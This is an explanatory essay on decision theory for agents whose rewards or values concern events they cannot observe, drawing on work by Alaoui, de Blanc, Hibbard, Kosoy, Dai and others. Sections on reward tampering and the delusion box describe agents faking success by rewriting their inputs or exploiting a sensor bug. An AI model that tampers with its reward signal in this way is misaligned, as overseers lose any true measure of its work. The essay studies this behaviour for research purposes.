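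Choices can also reveal finer details of these preferences. Alaoui suggests asking people to choose a lottery ticket for their favorite charity, knowing they will never learn what it pays. One ticket pays 400 for certain. The second pays 1,000 or nothing with equal probability, and the third pays 1,000, 400 or nothing, each with a one-third chance. He thinks someone might rank the third ticket highest and the certain 400 lowest. This violates independence, which requires the third ticket to rank between the other two because it is equivalent to a two-thirds chance of the second and a one-third chance of the certain 400.

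To allow for such rankings, Alaoui's general model includes a function *w* that adjusts probabilities. The value of an unresolved lottery is the *v* of its worst outcome, plus the increase in *v* from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by *w* of the probability of getting at least that better outcome. If *v* and *w* are both square roots, the third ticket scores √400 × √(2/3) + (√1,000 − √400) × √(1/3), or about 23.0. The second scores about 22.4 and the certain 400 scores 20. Alaoui calls this agent optimistic because the agent gives extra weight to the chance of a good outcome that he will never observe.

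People can make the same choice for different reasons. In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang that Alaoui discusses, people chose between keeping 6 and keeping 5. A hidden coin toss had decided which option would give a stranger 5 and which would give him 1, and they could look at the result for free. Of 32 people, 14 didn't look, and 12 of those took the 6. Some of them may have been willing to take the 6 even if they knew it left the stranger with 1. Others may be generous when they know the consequences, but were glad not to know them. In a group with nothing hidden, 14 of 19 people chose an even split of 5 each, which suggests that many belonged to the second type.

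Offering people buttons of different reliability also can't rule out that they are paying for a pleasant thought, because the thought may be more pleasant when the button is more reliable. But the same problem arises for gifts whose recipients write back, so it isn't specific to unobserved outcomes.

### Threats that nobody can check

A stranger tells you that he will simulate a quadrillion painful days in a sealed machine unless you give him ten dollars. You will never learn whether he meant it. If you think there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth, and each painful day counts as −50, the threat has an expected value of 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ × (−50) = −50,000. Losing ten dollars counts as −1, so it seems you should pay him, and pay again if he repeats the threat tomorrow. If you find him less credible than that, he can always make up for it by threatening to simulate more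 painful days.

Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument for acting as if God exists. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits it to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and suggests that an artificial agent might change its own utility function to become immune to it.

Not caring about unobserved events would not necessarily protect someone from the mugging. A person who cares only about her own observations has nothing to fear from a sealed machine, but the stranger could instead threaten to cause her an astronomical amount of pain. De Blanc proved that an agent whose utility depends only on its perceptions can run into the same problem.

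The St. Petersburg paradox shows how this happens. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gets 2 units of utility if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected utility is (1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + ..., or 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite.

De Blanc's agent gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate. Longer programs can have lower probabilities, but a computer must be able to calculate a positive lower limit for each one. The largest numbers that programs can specify grow faster with program length than any computable function. So if such programs can raise utility above any limit, infinitely many environments have a utility that, multiplied by their probability, is at least 1. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If utility is unlimited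 in both directions, expected utility is always undefined, and the agent can't compare pressing with not pressing.

The theorem also limits how far you can answer the stranger by believing him less the more victims he names. If your probability for *N* painful days is below 1/(50*N*), the expected loss from his threat is less than 1, and you can keep your ten dollars. But no agent that meets de Blanc's conditions can assign probabilities this way for every environment.

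The other solution is to bound utility. According to *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019), Karl Menger showed in 1934 that every such gamble has a finite price only if utility is bounded. Kenneth Arrow later proved that, under his conditions for expected utility, utility must have both an upper and a lower bound. Alaoui's utility functions are bounded too. If your best and worst possible outcomes are a million units of utility apart, a threat with a one-in-a-trillion chance of coming true can lower your expected utility by at most a millionth of a unit, however many victims the stranger names.

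*Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* summarizes Robert Aumann's argument that utility has a limit. If it had none, then for any chance of winning, however small, there would be a prize so good that you'd give up a long and happy life for that chance, and die immediately if you lost. Hardly anyone would accept such a gamble for a personal prize. People may be less sure if the prize is the rescue of a billion strangers.

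It is hard to say where the limit should be. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) reports an objection that any limit is subjective and would differ between people and circumstances. It also mentions an argument from neuroscience that subjective value should level off because neurons can fire only so fast. This argument supports a limit on how bad something can feel to you, but not on how bad a quadrillion painful days would be for the people living through them. The mugging is therefore harder to escape for someone who cares about those people than for someone who cares only about her own experiences, which a short life and a finite brain may limit anyway.

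A limit also makes the value of the button depend on distant events. Suppose *n* painful days have a utility of −1,000,000 × 50*n* / (1,000,000 + 50*n*). One painful day on its own still counts as about −50. But if a million painful days are already happening elsewhere, another one adds only about −0.02, and preventing it would no longer be worth ten dollars. You would have to estimate how much pain exists in places you will never hear from before deciding whether to help one person.

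In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes replacing expected utility with a weaker rule called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Taken alone, pressing the button doesn't dominate, because it reaches −50 only 90 percent of the time and not pressing always does. But anyone who cares about the total value in the world is very uncertain about how much value there is elsewhere. Tarsney shows that when this background uncertainty is large enough, many gambles with higher expected value dominate their alternatives. Pressing a button that usually works could be one of them. The rule doesn't require gambling on sufficiently small chances of extreme outcomes, so you may be free to refuse the stranger.

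## Models of agents whose rewards they do not perceive

An agent like de Blanc's, which values only its own perceptions, would never pay for the button. Other researchers have tried to define artificial agents that value the world itself. They have to explain how such an agent could learn to do well when it can't see how well it is doing.

In most of these models, at each time step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation. The agent's *history* is the list of its actions and observations so far. The environment's *state* includes everything about it that affects what happens next. An observation usually reveals only part of the state.

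A utility function over observations scores what the agent's sensors report, and a utility function over states scores the actual state of the world. The two scores agree as long as the sensors work. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car with a bug in its GPS receiver. The car can exploit the bug to appear to be at its destination without going there, so it stops driving. A car whose utility depended on its real position would have no reason to stop.

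### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives several idealized agents a device for rewriting their own inputs, called a delusion box. The agent chooses a function *d* along with its ordinary action, and when the environment sends an observation *o*, the agent receives *d*(*o*) instead. It could choose a *d* that turns every observation into a report of complete success. The delusion box resembles Nozick's experience machine, except that the agent operates it from inside.

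| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| reinforcement-learning | the reward signal among its observations | yes |
| goal-seeking | reaching a goal quickly, judged by its observations | yes |
| prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next observation | yes |
| knowledge-seeking | ending up with a history it had thought improbable | not consistently |

Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent believes the box exists with probability *P*, and the highest possible reward is 1. If it tries to use the box, it expects a reward of at least *P*. If it doesn't, it gets some average reward *r* below 1 in a world with a box and at most 1 in a world without one, so it expects at most *rP* + (1 − *P*). With *r* = 0.8 and *P* = 0.5, it expects at least 0.5 from trying to use the box and at most 0.9 otherwise, so it may well do honest work. But exploring can make the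 agent almost certain that the box exists. At *P* = 0.9, it expects at least 0.9 from trying to use the box and at most 0.82 otherwise, so it uses the box.

The agent can do this even when it knows that it wrote the input itself, because its utility function depends only on the number, not on where the number came from. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because an input that never changes is easy to predict. For the same reason, the knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box, since it can't surprise itself with inputs it has chosen.

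### Utility calculated from a model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, but he takes the problem seriously and proposes a remedy based on an example about his dogs. He can't see them as he writes, but he believes they are in the kitchen and, since he can't hear them, that they are resting. He cares about their happiness, and he judges that they are reasonably happy from his idea of the world rather than from anything he can currently see.

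An agent built this way works in two steps. It first uses its history *h* to infer a model *q* of the environment. It then calculates utility from the states that the model describes, weighting each possible sequence of states *z* by its probability:

*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*).

Hibbard gives an example of a small environment with three variables, each either on or off. The agent sees two of them and gets 1 point whenever its action matches the third. The variables usually run through a repeating cycle of seven configurations, with a 1 percent chance of a break at each step. The third variable always has the value that one of the visible ones had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can match it every time. The agent can also overwrite what it sees. Hibbard proves that it doesn't, because overwriting its observations wouldn't change the third variable and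 would leave the agent guessing after enough breaks in the cycle.

The proof covers only this example, and Hibbard acknowledges that he has not extended it to any broad class of agents. He also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would have no further use for observations. It wants observations only to help it choose. So if it valued the simulated day, it would press the button and then have no objection to taking the drug, because it would have nothing left to decide.

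The designer of such an agent has to describe what it should value before it has learned what the world contains. Hibbard's agent is told to match "the environment variable that is not observed," so it must find a variable in its model that fits this description. Its model will have one, because two on/off variables have only four combinations and can't produce a cycle of seven states, so any adequate model needs a third. If the hidden variable had no effect on anything the agent saw, the shortest model would leave it out, and the instruction would refer to nothing. The workings of a sealed machine are what Yudkowsky calls an implied invisible, so a good model would include them. But the agent would depend entirely on that model, and errors in it could be dangerous. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair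 dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

### Hidden rewards and regret

An agent with a utility function over states also has to learn which actions lead to good states. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) asks when this is possible. Her first example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice usually won't see the result when it happens, and may never see it. Her observations could be the same whether or not the person survives, so what she cares about can't be a function of her history.

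Researchers measure learning by *regret*, the difference between an agent's expected score and what it would score if it had known the true environment from the start. Kosoy shows with a small example that regret can stay high forever. The environment starts in a state worth ½. After that, it is always in a good state worth 1 or a bad state worth 0, depending on whether the agent's last action was *plus* or *minus*. On one hypothesis, *plus* leads to the good state and *minus* to the bad one, and on the other, the reverse is true. The agent receives the same blank observation whatever it does.

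Suppose the agent thinks the two hypotheses equally likely and has a discount factor γ of 0.9, so that each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. An agent that knew the truth would score 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which is 9.5. The ignorant agent expects ½ at every step, for a total of 5, so its regret is 4.5. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives an average regret of 0.45 per step. As γ approaches 1 and the agent looks further ahead, this average rises toward ½, whereas a successful learner's would fall to zero because its early mistakes would matter less and less.

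Kosoy shows that replacing the hidden reward with the agent's own estimate of it doesn't change the expected utility of any course of action. But here the estimate is always ½, so even the agent that knows the truth would score 5. The regret would therefore be zero, as if the ignorant agent had nothing left to learn, even though it has no idea which action is right.

### Rewards that an experiment could measure

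Kosoy's solution is to attach rewards to *instrumental states* instead of to states that are only labels in somebody's model. An instrumental state is a complete set of forecasts, which gives the probability of every series of observations for every way the agent might act from now on. Two states with the same forecasts are the same instrumental state, so the good and bad states in the example are one instrumental state.

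An *instrumental reward function* assigns a number to each instrumental state. It must be continuous, so two states have nearly the same reward if their forecasts differ only in the very distant future. It must also be affine, which means that an even mixture of two states has a reward halfway between theirs. This is required because no observation could distinguish the mixture from a coin toss between the two states, and under the axioms of expected utility the coin toss has a value halfway between theirs.

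Her equivalence theorem is that a reward function is instrumental if and only if it is the average score of some experiment. An experiment here is any way of acting that is certain to end, together with a bounded score for what the agent saw. The score estimates the reward of the state in which the experiment began, even if the experiment destroys that state.

For example, suppose that having a paperclip in a box is worth 1 and having none is worth 0. An agent looking through the box's blurry window thinks it sees a paperclip 75 percent of the time if there is one, and 25 percent of the time if there isn't. The agent scores 1.5 when it thinks it sees a paperclip and −0.5 when it doesn't. If the paperclip is there, the average score is (0.75 × 1.5) − (0.25 × 0.5) = 1. If it isn't, the average is (0.25 × 1.5) − (0.75 × 0.5) = 0. The average score therefore equals the true value in both cases,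 though a single look may be misleading.

Kosoy imagines a more awkward box for Clippy, a fictional AI that values only paperclips. Levers on the outside control machinery inside that can bend scrap metal into paperclips. Clippy can open a shutter to look in, but opening it makes the machinery thrash and ruin whatever it has made. So Clippy should open the shutter now and then to find out which lever movements work, and otherwise keep it closed. Most of the paperclips it values will exist while it can't see them.

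Kosoy also proves a limit on regret for a simpler setting, in which the agent can see the state but doesn't know what it is worth. She compares it to a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell the metals apart at a glance but has to weigh some balls to learn which metal is heavier. As γ approaches 1, average regret is at most a constant times

∛[(τ + *t*)(*D*₁ + 1)(*D*₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))].

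Here *t* is the longest average time that an experiment takes, and τ measures how much the agent can lose from a bad starting position. *D*₁ and *D*₂ measure how complicated the possible reward functions are. The bound goes to zero as the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), grows, so the agent learns. It shrinks more slowly than the corresponding bound for visible rewards, which has a square root instead of a cube root. If the horizon grows from 100 steps to 10,000, the cube-root bound shrinks by a factor of about 3.7, while a square-root bound would shrink by a factor of about 7.

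In the proof given in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable each one now seems. It acts on that hypothesis for a while, then runs a reward experiment before picking again. This works only if the agent can recover from its mistakes, so the theorem assumes that no mistake is irreversible.

### A machine that no experiment reaches

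Kosoy's model can represent a preference about the simulated day if the locked room has a monitor, even one that nobody switches on. Somebody could look, so an instrumental reward function can rank the contented day above the painful one. If the machine has no outputs and nobody has the key to its contents, the agent's forecasts are the same after either day, so the two days are one instrumental state and must have the same reward.

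An agent could instead value having the contented program loaded into the machine, which an engineer can check before sealing the machine. But an agent that values the loading would be just as satisfied if the machine broke down at the first step.

Kosoy compares caring about wholly unobservable rewards to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence would make no difference to how the world behaves. The comparison doesn't fit the sealed simulation, because you had good evidence about the machine when you chose, and nobody has evidence about the monster. In Kosoy's two-action example, an agent that had good reason to give the *plus* hypothesis a probability of 0.9 would always choose *plus* and expect 0.5 + (0.9 × 9) = 8.6. Its preference and plan are both sensible, but if the other hypothesis is true, it will keep choosing the bad state and never find out.

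The agent's own destruction raises the same difficulty. The discussion section of *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot observes nothing after its destruction, all the worlds in which it no longer exists are one instrumental state. The robot can't prefer the ones in which the person survives, so the person's survival gives it no reason to block the bullets.

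Kosoy considers dropping the requirement that the agent be able to learn, and requiring only that it do what is best according to its initial probabilities. This allows any hidden reward, but it gives no guarantee of how well the agent will do in the actual world, and the calculations are intractable. She also suggests giving the agent an outside advisor whose beliefs it would come to act on. The agent would then be only as reliable as the advisor, who can't see into the sealed machine either. She speculates that people who die for others may be following such advice from their society.

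### Assuming the worst

In a *monitored Markov decision process*, a separate process called the monitor determines whether the agent sees each reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot whose human supervisor goes home. The robot stops receiving rewards, but its task hasn't changed, since the supervisor would have given the same rewards if she had stayed.

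Programmers often make an agent explore by having it assume that any action it hasn't tried will bring a high reward. When the agent tries the action and sees a disappointing reward, it lowers its estimate. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) explains that this method can fail when the agent can't always observe its rewards. If the agent never sees the reward for an action, it never lowers its estimate, and it may keep choosing that action forever.

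Kazemipour and colleagues propose the opposite assumption, that any reward the agent has never seen is the lowest possible. Suppose that going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. Their algorithm spends some episodes only trying to observe rewards it hasn't yet seen, and applies the assumption in the others. It ends up choosing the gold, even if the treasure is on the left.

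They prove that, with high probability, the algorithm comes within any chosen distance ε of the best worst-case policy on all but a limited number of steps, even if some rewards are never observable. The limit grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of observing a reward. This is the most relevant recent result for the sealed simulation, because Kosoy's regret bound doesn't cover rewards that nothing can reveal. The algorithm did better than the best earlier method on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about as well on the other five.

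In a separate test, the agent had to cross a grid to a treasure chest worth 1 point. It lost 10 points whenever it stepped on certain squares, but it never saw this loss. The new algorithm learned to avoid these squares, while the earlier one kept visiting them. But every square with a hidden reward had the worst possible reward, so the test could not show how much reward a pessimistic agent misses when the hidden reward is good.

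In the button case, a pessimistic agent makes the same choice as an agent that doesn't care about the simulated person. In the earlier figures, the painful day counts as −50 and paying the ten dollars as −1. Because the pessimistic agent can never see how the day went, it assumes −50 whether or not it presses. Pressing therefore scores −51 and not pressing scores −50, so the agent keeps its money.

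### Plants and cacti

This pessimistic agent treats each unseen reward as completely unknown. People, however, expect unseen cases to resemble those they have seen. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) tests an agent that does the same. The agent is a simulated robot that waters plants in a room of 100 squares. It gets 1 point for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It sees these rewards only in the left half of the room.

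Strictly speaking, the task has no solution, because nothing the robot sees rules out that watering is bad in the right half. But a neural network trained to predict rewards from the left half generalized its predictions to the right half, and the robot did almost equally well in both. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put four cacti in the right half. The robot loses a point for watering a cactus, but never sees the loss. The cacti looked different from the other plants in the robot's input, but it watered them about as often.

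In a third experiment, they put cacti on both sides of the room and unfamiliar plants on the right, then trained 500 networks on the left half only. The networks started from different random settings, so their predictions could differ for plants missing from their training data. A cautious robot repeatedly drew ten of the networks and planned using the one that predicted the worst result. It watered one kind of unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often as the ordinary robot did, and it still watered the familiar plants. This is less drastic than assuming the worst about everything unseen, but it helps only where the networks disagree. If they all made the same mistake about cacti, the cautious robot would water the cacti too.

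Anyone deciding about the sealed simulation is in the robot's position on the right side of the room. Engineers can run the same program on a hundred open machines and read the logs, and if the button works in all of them, it will probably work in the sealed one. This inference is like expecting the plants on the right to need water. But engineers can't tell from the logs whether the simulated person feels anything, even on the open machines. To judge that, the chooser has to extend what she knows about people and animals to a computer, and no later observation will correct her if the computer differs from them as a cactus differs from other plants.

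## Models of agents whose preferences are about computations

A person who presses the button wants the machine to run one program rather than another. Some theorists have described agents that, by definition, value the running of programs rather than their own perceptions or the state of an environment. Wei Dai proposed an early model of this kind, updateless decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

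Dai asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, *S*, which receives an input *X* containing all its memories and sensory data and has to return an output *Y*. The first consequences of returning *Y* are mathematical, because any program that calls *S* with the input *X* will receive *Y*. The choice also determines what happens in programs that use a different algorithm instead of *S*, if that algorithm always gives the same outputs. Dai treats the physical world as another program that contains *S*.

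The agent doesn't know which program its world corresponds to, so it starts with a list of candidates, *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on. An execution history *Eᵢ* is a complete record of what *Pᵢ* does. The agent's utility function *U* gives a number to each combination of histories, one for every program on the list. It returns the output *Y* with the highest value of

Σ *P_Y*(⟨*E*₁, *E*₂, …⟩) × *U*(⟨*E*₁, *E*₂, …⟩),

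where *P_Y* is the probability of each combination if *S* returns *Y*. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out this version more formally, along with an improvement that Dai made later.

Nothing in *U* refers to what the agent sees. If one of the programs describes a world that contains a sealed simulation, that program's history includes the simulated day, so *U* can already rank a contented day above a painful one.

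The theory is called updateless because the agent never discards possibilities that its evidence rules out. It ignores a program only when the agent's output would make no difference to what happens in that program. Dai shows that this usually gives the same results as ordinary learning. Suppose an agent has to predict the color of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls, and is scored on accuracy. The rule with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the proportion of red balls among those still in the urn. After one red ball, the agent should put the chance of another at 4/9, which is also the answer ordinary learning gives.

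### Counterfactual mugging

The two approaches differ when somebody else responds to what the agent would have done. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, an honest being called Omega, which can predict your decisions, tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You already know that the coin landed tails, so you would get nothing in return for paying.

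People disagree about whether to pay. According to a wiki entry also titled *Counterfactual Mugging*, Yudkowsky argued that most people would pay if Omega regularly made such offers, while Nesov pointed out that one could take the maxim "rationalists should win" as a reason to refuse.

Dai's agent pays. It treats the whole story as a program that could run with either result of the toss. If the agent begins with $100 and is disposed to pay, it ends up with nothing after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If it is disposed to refuse, it has $100 either way. Paying has the higher average as long as Omega predicts correctly more than 50.5 percent of the time.

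*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the probability of one half in this calculation comes from. The coin was fair, but you now know how it landed. An updateless agent still gives each outcome a weight of one half, as though it still cared about the world where the coin landed heads.

Paying doesn't prove that someone has such a stake. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result. People who always pay are certain to gain $9,900, while people who always refuse get nothing. Someone who cares only about her actual bank balance would therefore want to be disposed to pay. In Nesov's version, she might pay because she thinks it wise to follow the policy she would have chosen before the toss, even if she doesn't care what happens in a world where the coin landed heads.

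### A holiday that nobody simulates

Suppose the prize is a month's holiday at a destination of your choice instead of $10,000. The coin lands tails, so the holiday never happens. To make its offer, Omega only has to predict whether you would pay. Neither you nor Omega works out where you would have gone or what you would have eaten there. You might still find the holiday attractive enough to hand over the $100.

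If you pay for the sake of the person who would have gone on holiday, you care about a world that nobody ever simulates. You can still reason about the holiday in outline, and it is enough to guide your choice that you know the holiday would have happened if your policy was to pay, and that you enjoy holidays. This is a reply to the objection that you can't influence such a world without simulating it, because otherwise your choice has nothing to affect.

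Another argument is that it would be odd to care about simulated worlds but not unsimulated ones. Suppose someone will simulate a certain world only if a thousand coins all land the same way. You would presumably give that world very little weight. Lowering the chance of simulation from almost zero to exactly zero seems a small change, so perhaps it shouldn't determine whether the world counts.

It may be wrong to measure the change in advance, when it is small. If the thousand coins do land the same way and the simulation contains torture, someone suffers who would not have suffered if nobody had run it. A person who would pay ten dollars to free the prisoner in the box would presumably not pay if she learned that the box was empty, however vividly she could describe what a prisoner would have felt.

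Pressing the button can bring about a contented day in the sealed simulation, but paying Omega can only make it true that you would have had a holiday if the coin had landed heads. A person can want that conditional statement to be true, and Dai's formalism can represent this preference. But a mentalist has no reason to value the holiday, because nobody experiences it.

Dai suggests designing a general decision theory for a universe in which every mathematical structure exists physically. He also considers that we might have preferences directly about mathematical structures, in which case they wouldn't need to exist physically to matter to us. An agent still couldn't change most mathematical facts, such as the value of 7 × 9, because it could influence only structures that logically depend on its own output.

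Dai's proposal left open how the agent can be uncertain about mathematical facts and how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs. For the first problem, Dai simply assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine." In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) compare several versions of the theory and ask under what conditions agents that follow it would keep their properties over time.

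### Probability as a measure of concern

If an agent's preferences about each program don't depend on what happens in the others, its utility function splits into a weight for each program and a utility for each of that program's histories. The weights look like probabilities, but they are also part of the agent's preferences. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers four accounts of what such numbers mean.

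| Which possible worlds are real | What a probability measures |
|---|---|
| only one | your belief about which one it is |
| all of them | your belief about which one you are in |
| all of them, to different degrees | how real a world is |
| all of them | how much you care about a world |

The last account is possible because expected utility depends only on the product of a probability and a utility. In the earlier figures, the contented day was worth 60 units more than the painful one and the button worked 90 percent of the time, so pressing it was worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 units. Someone who gives the button a 45 percent chance of working, but cares twice as much about the simulated person, also values pressing it at 0.45 × 120 = 54 units and would pay the same amount to do so.

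Normally we could tell these two people apart by offering them bets on whether the button works. But if the machine is sealed, nobody can settle the bet. Even if somebody could, a person who didn't care much about worlds where the button works wouldn't care much about winning money in them either. So if someone refuses to press the button, her choice alone may not show whether she doubts that it works or doesn't care about what the machine contains.

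Dai's main objection to all four accounts is that the weights seem arbitrary. Before an agent has observed anything, its weights ought to reflect complete ignorance, but any set of weights already contains some information. For example, giving more weight to shorter programs requires choosing a programming language, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Dai leans toward the fourth account because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He concedes that this account may just add another hard problem about values to those we already have.

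One of Dai's readers objected that if we can choose which worlds to care about, we should choose the ones where we get everything we want. He would rather not care about worlds that obey the usual laws, since he can die in those worlds. Dai replied that people can't choose how much they care about each world, any more than they can make themselves happy by deciding to give every outcome infinite utility. He then asked whether the reader would put all his money into lottery tickets if someone proved to him that all possible worlds are real. If not, the reader evidently also cares about the worlds in which he loses.

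The reader answered that he had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and it hadn't worked, so he expects his future experiences to follow the usual laws too. This answer is natural if probabilities are beliefs. On the fourth account, the caring account, there are also worlds in which the wishes came true, and he can learn from his failures only which kind of world he is in, not which worlds he should care about. His refusal to buy lottery tickets fits both accounts. The caring account therefore describes choices consistently, but those choices are not evidence that it is the right account.

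### Which computations does the world run?

Dai's agent can care about any program, whether or not anything runs it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of *infra-Bayesian physicalism* adds an account of what it means for the physical world to run a program. Kosoy explains the theory informally in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

She wants such a theory partly because of a problem with agents that describe the world entirely in terms of their own inputs. If someone throws a towel over such an agent's camera, it may take seriously the hypothesis that the constants of physics change whenever every pixel is black. That event is simple to describe in terms of the agent's inputs but extremely complicated to describe in terms of particles, and no physicist would expect the laws of nature to depend on it. Kosoy and Appel want an agent to describe the world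 without giving itself a special place, and then to locate itself by working out where in the world its code is running.

These models begin with the set Γ of possible answers to all the computations under consideration. Each member γ is like an answer sheet that gives a result for every program. One sheet might give 63 for 7 × 9 and another 42. The sheets also cover larger programs, such as one that computes what a simulated person does at noon, given everything that happened to him that morning.

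Under the test that Kosoy applied to Alice's encrypted emails, the physical world *fixes* an answer if history would have been different had the answer been different. Let α be the set of sheets that physical history does not rule out. If every sheet in α gives 63 as the product of 7 and 9, the world instantiates that multiplication, perhaps because somebody did the calculation or arranged 63 chairs in seven rows of nine. If the sheets in α give different products, nothing in physical history depends on the product.

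This agrees with the causal reply to the waterfall argument, because the water would have fallen the same way whatever the simulated person did at noon.

An agent in this theory holds a joint belief, Θ, about answer sheets and physical histories. It is not a single probability distribution but a set of them (strictly speaking, their totals can be less than 1). The agent doesn't consider any of these distributions more likely than the others, and it judges each plan by the worst of them. The *bridge transform* turns Θ into a belief about triples (γ, α, φ), where φ is a physical history. A distribution over triples has to pass two tests:

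1. γ is always a member of α, so the correct sheet is never one that physical history has ruled out.
2. Take any rule *s* that replaces each sheet with a sheet. Apply it to γ, and throw out the cases where the new sheet isn't in α. If we then ignore α, the result must be something that Θ already allows.

The second test means that the answers can change freely as long as they agree with everything that physical history has fixed.

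### A lamp and three answers

Suppose a program can return 1, 2 or 3, so Γ has three members. A lamp lights if the program returns 1 and stays dark otherwise. The agent knows how the lamp works but doesn't know what the program returns.

If the lamp is dark, α can be {2, 3}, because replacing 2 with 3 describes a dark lamp and an answer of 3, which the agent's belief allows. But α can't be {1, 2}, because replacing 2 with 1 would describe a dark lamp and an answer of 1, which the agent knows is impossible. If the lamp is lit, α can only be {1}. So a dark lamp rules out an answer of 1 but need not determine whether the answer is 2 or 3, and the program may be only partly instantiated.

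When the lamp is unreliable, instantiation is probabilistic. Suppose that another program returns 0 or 1, and the lamp lights 90 percent of the time if the answer is 1 and 20 percent of the time if it is 0. We can describe this lamp as ignoring the answer 30 percent of the time and displaying it the other 70 percent. According to the theory, the world runs the program with a probability of at least 0.7. This number is the total variation distance (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the lamp's behavior when the answer is 1 and its behavior when the answer is 0.

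The example would not work if the agent had ordinary probabilities for the answers. Suppose there is no lamp and the agent gives each of the three answers a probability of exactly 1/3. If α contained all three, the second test would let us replace every answer with 1, which would raise the probability of 1 from 1/3 to certainty. That would contradict the agent's beliefs, so α can contain only one answer at a time. The agent would then have to conclude that the world runs the program even though nothing physical depends on it. The theory therefore requires agents to be uncertain about computations without having definite probabilities for them.

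This also shows that the bridge transform depends on what the agent believes. If an agent starts out certain of a program's answer, the theory treats that answer as fixed. That seems wrong for a sealed machine, whose contents shouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. Kosoy and Appel's partial reply is that the agent is itself part of the physical world, and once it has learned an answer, its memory depends on that answer. They suspect that rational agents could agree about which computations the world runs, but have not proved it.

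### Unobserved events and exact copies

The agent tries to minimize a *loss* that depends on what the computations return (γ) and which of them the world runs (α). Kosoy tells Filan that she cares about some people's suffering even though she doesn't see it. The loss can represent this by depending on whether the world runs the computation that amounts to a person suffering.

The theory therefore includes unobserved events from the beginning. In the sealed simulation, the voltages on the chip would be different if the simulated person's day went differently, so the physical history determines what happened that day, whether or not anyone outside ever looks. The two possible days can have different losses here, whereas Kosoy's earlier theory of imperceptible rewards had to give them the same reward because no experiment could distinguish them. An agent that cares only about its own experiences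 is a special case, whose loss depends on whether the world runs the agent's code with pleasant inputs.

Such an agent can value things only as computations. To want many paperclips, it needs a model of physics in which "paperclip" is defined, and it then wants the world to run the computations that describe a paperclip-filled version of that model. A sufficiently detailed simulation of paperclips will satisfy it as well as real ones. Filan asks about a quantum universe that contains a simulation of a classical one, and a classical universe that contains a simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy agrees that her agents couldn't really prefer either. Many people won't accept this, including the conservationist who places no value on a simulated oak.

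In this theory, a thousand identical runs of a painful day have the same loss as one, because α records only which answers are fixed, and fixing the same answer twice leaves it unchanged. Kosoy considers the number of copies meaningless, citing the same puzzles about thick wires and repeated calculations that make duplicates hard to count. Runs that differ do count separately, so if the world runs the agent's code with a red room as input and also with a green room, both experiences matter.

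An agent can also learn a good deal about a computation without it being run anywhere. For example, you don't have to simulate burning a person to be confident that the simulated person would hate it. An agent that wants to avoid creating pain while it thinks can therefore reason in outline and leave the details uncomputed. The imaginary holiday example relied on the same kind of reasoning.

### More is never worse

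The original bridge transform can establish that the world runs a program, but never that the world doesn't. When the lamp is dark, the transform allows α to be {2, 3}, but it also allows {2} and {3}, because something other than the lamp might depend on the exact answer.

Kosoy and Appel did this because any description of the world might leave out smaller processes. Kosoy imagines, for example, that something beneath the quantum fields could encode large numbers of suffering people. They wanted a more detailed description to narrow down the agent's beliefs without ever contradicting them. If the agent had already ruled out a program based on a less detailed description, a more detailed one might contradict that belief.

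But the agent also assumes the worst case. If it wants a painful program not to run, the worst case is always that the program is running somewhere, and the agent can't change that. In effect, the agent's loss can never rise when the world runs more programs, which Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*.

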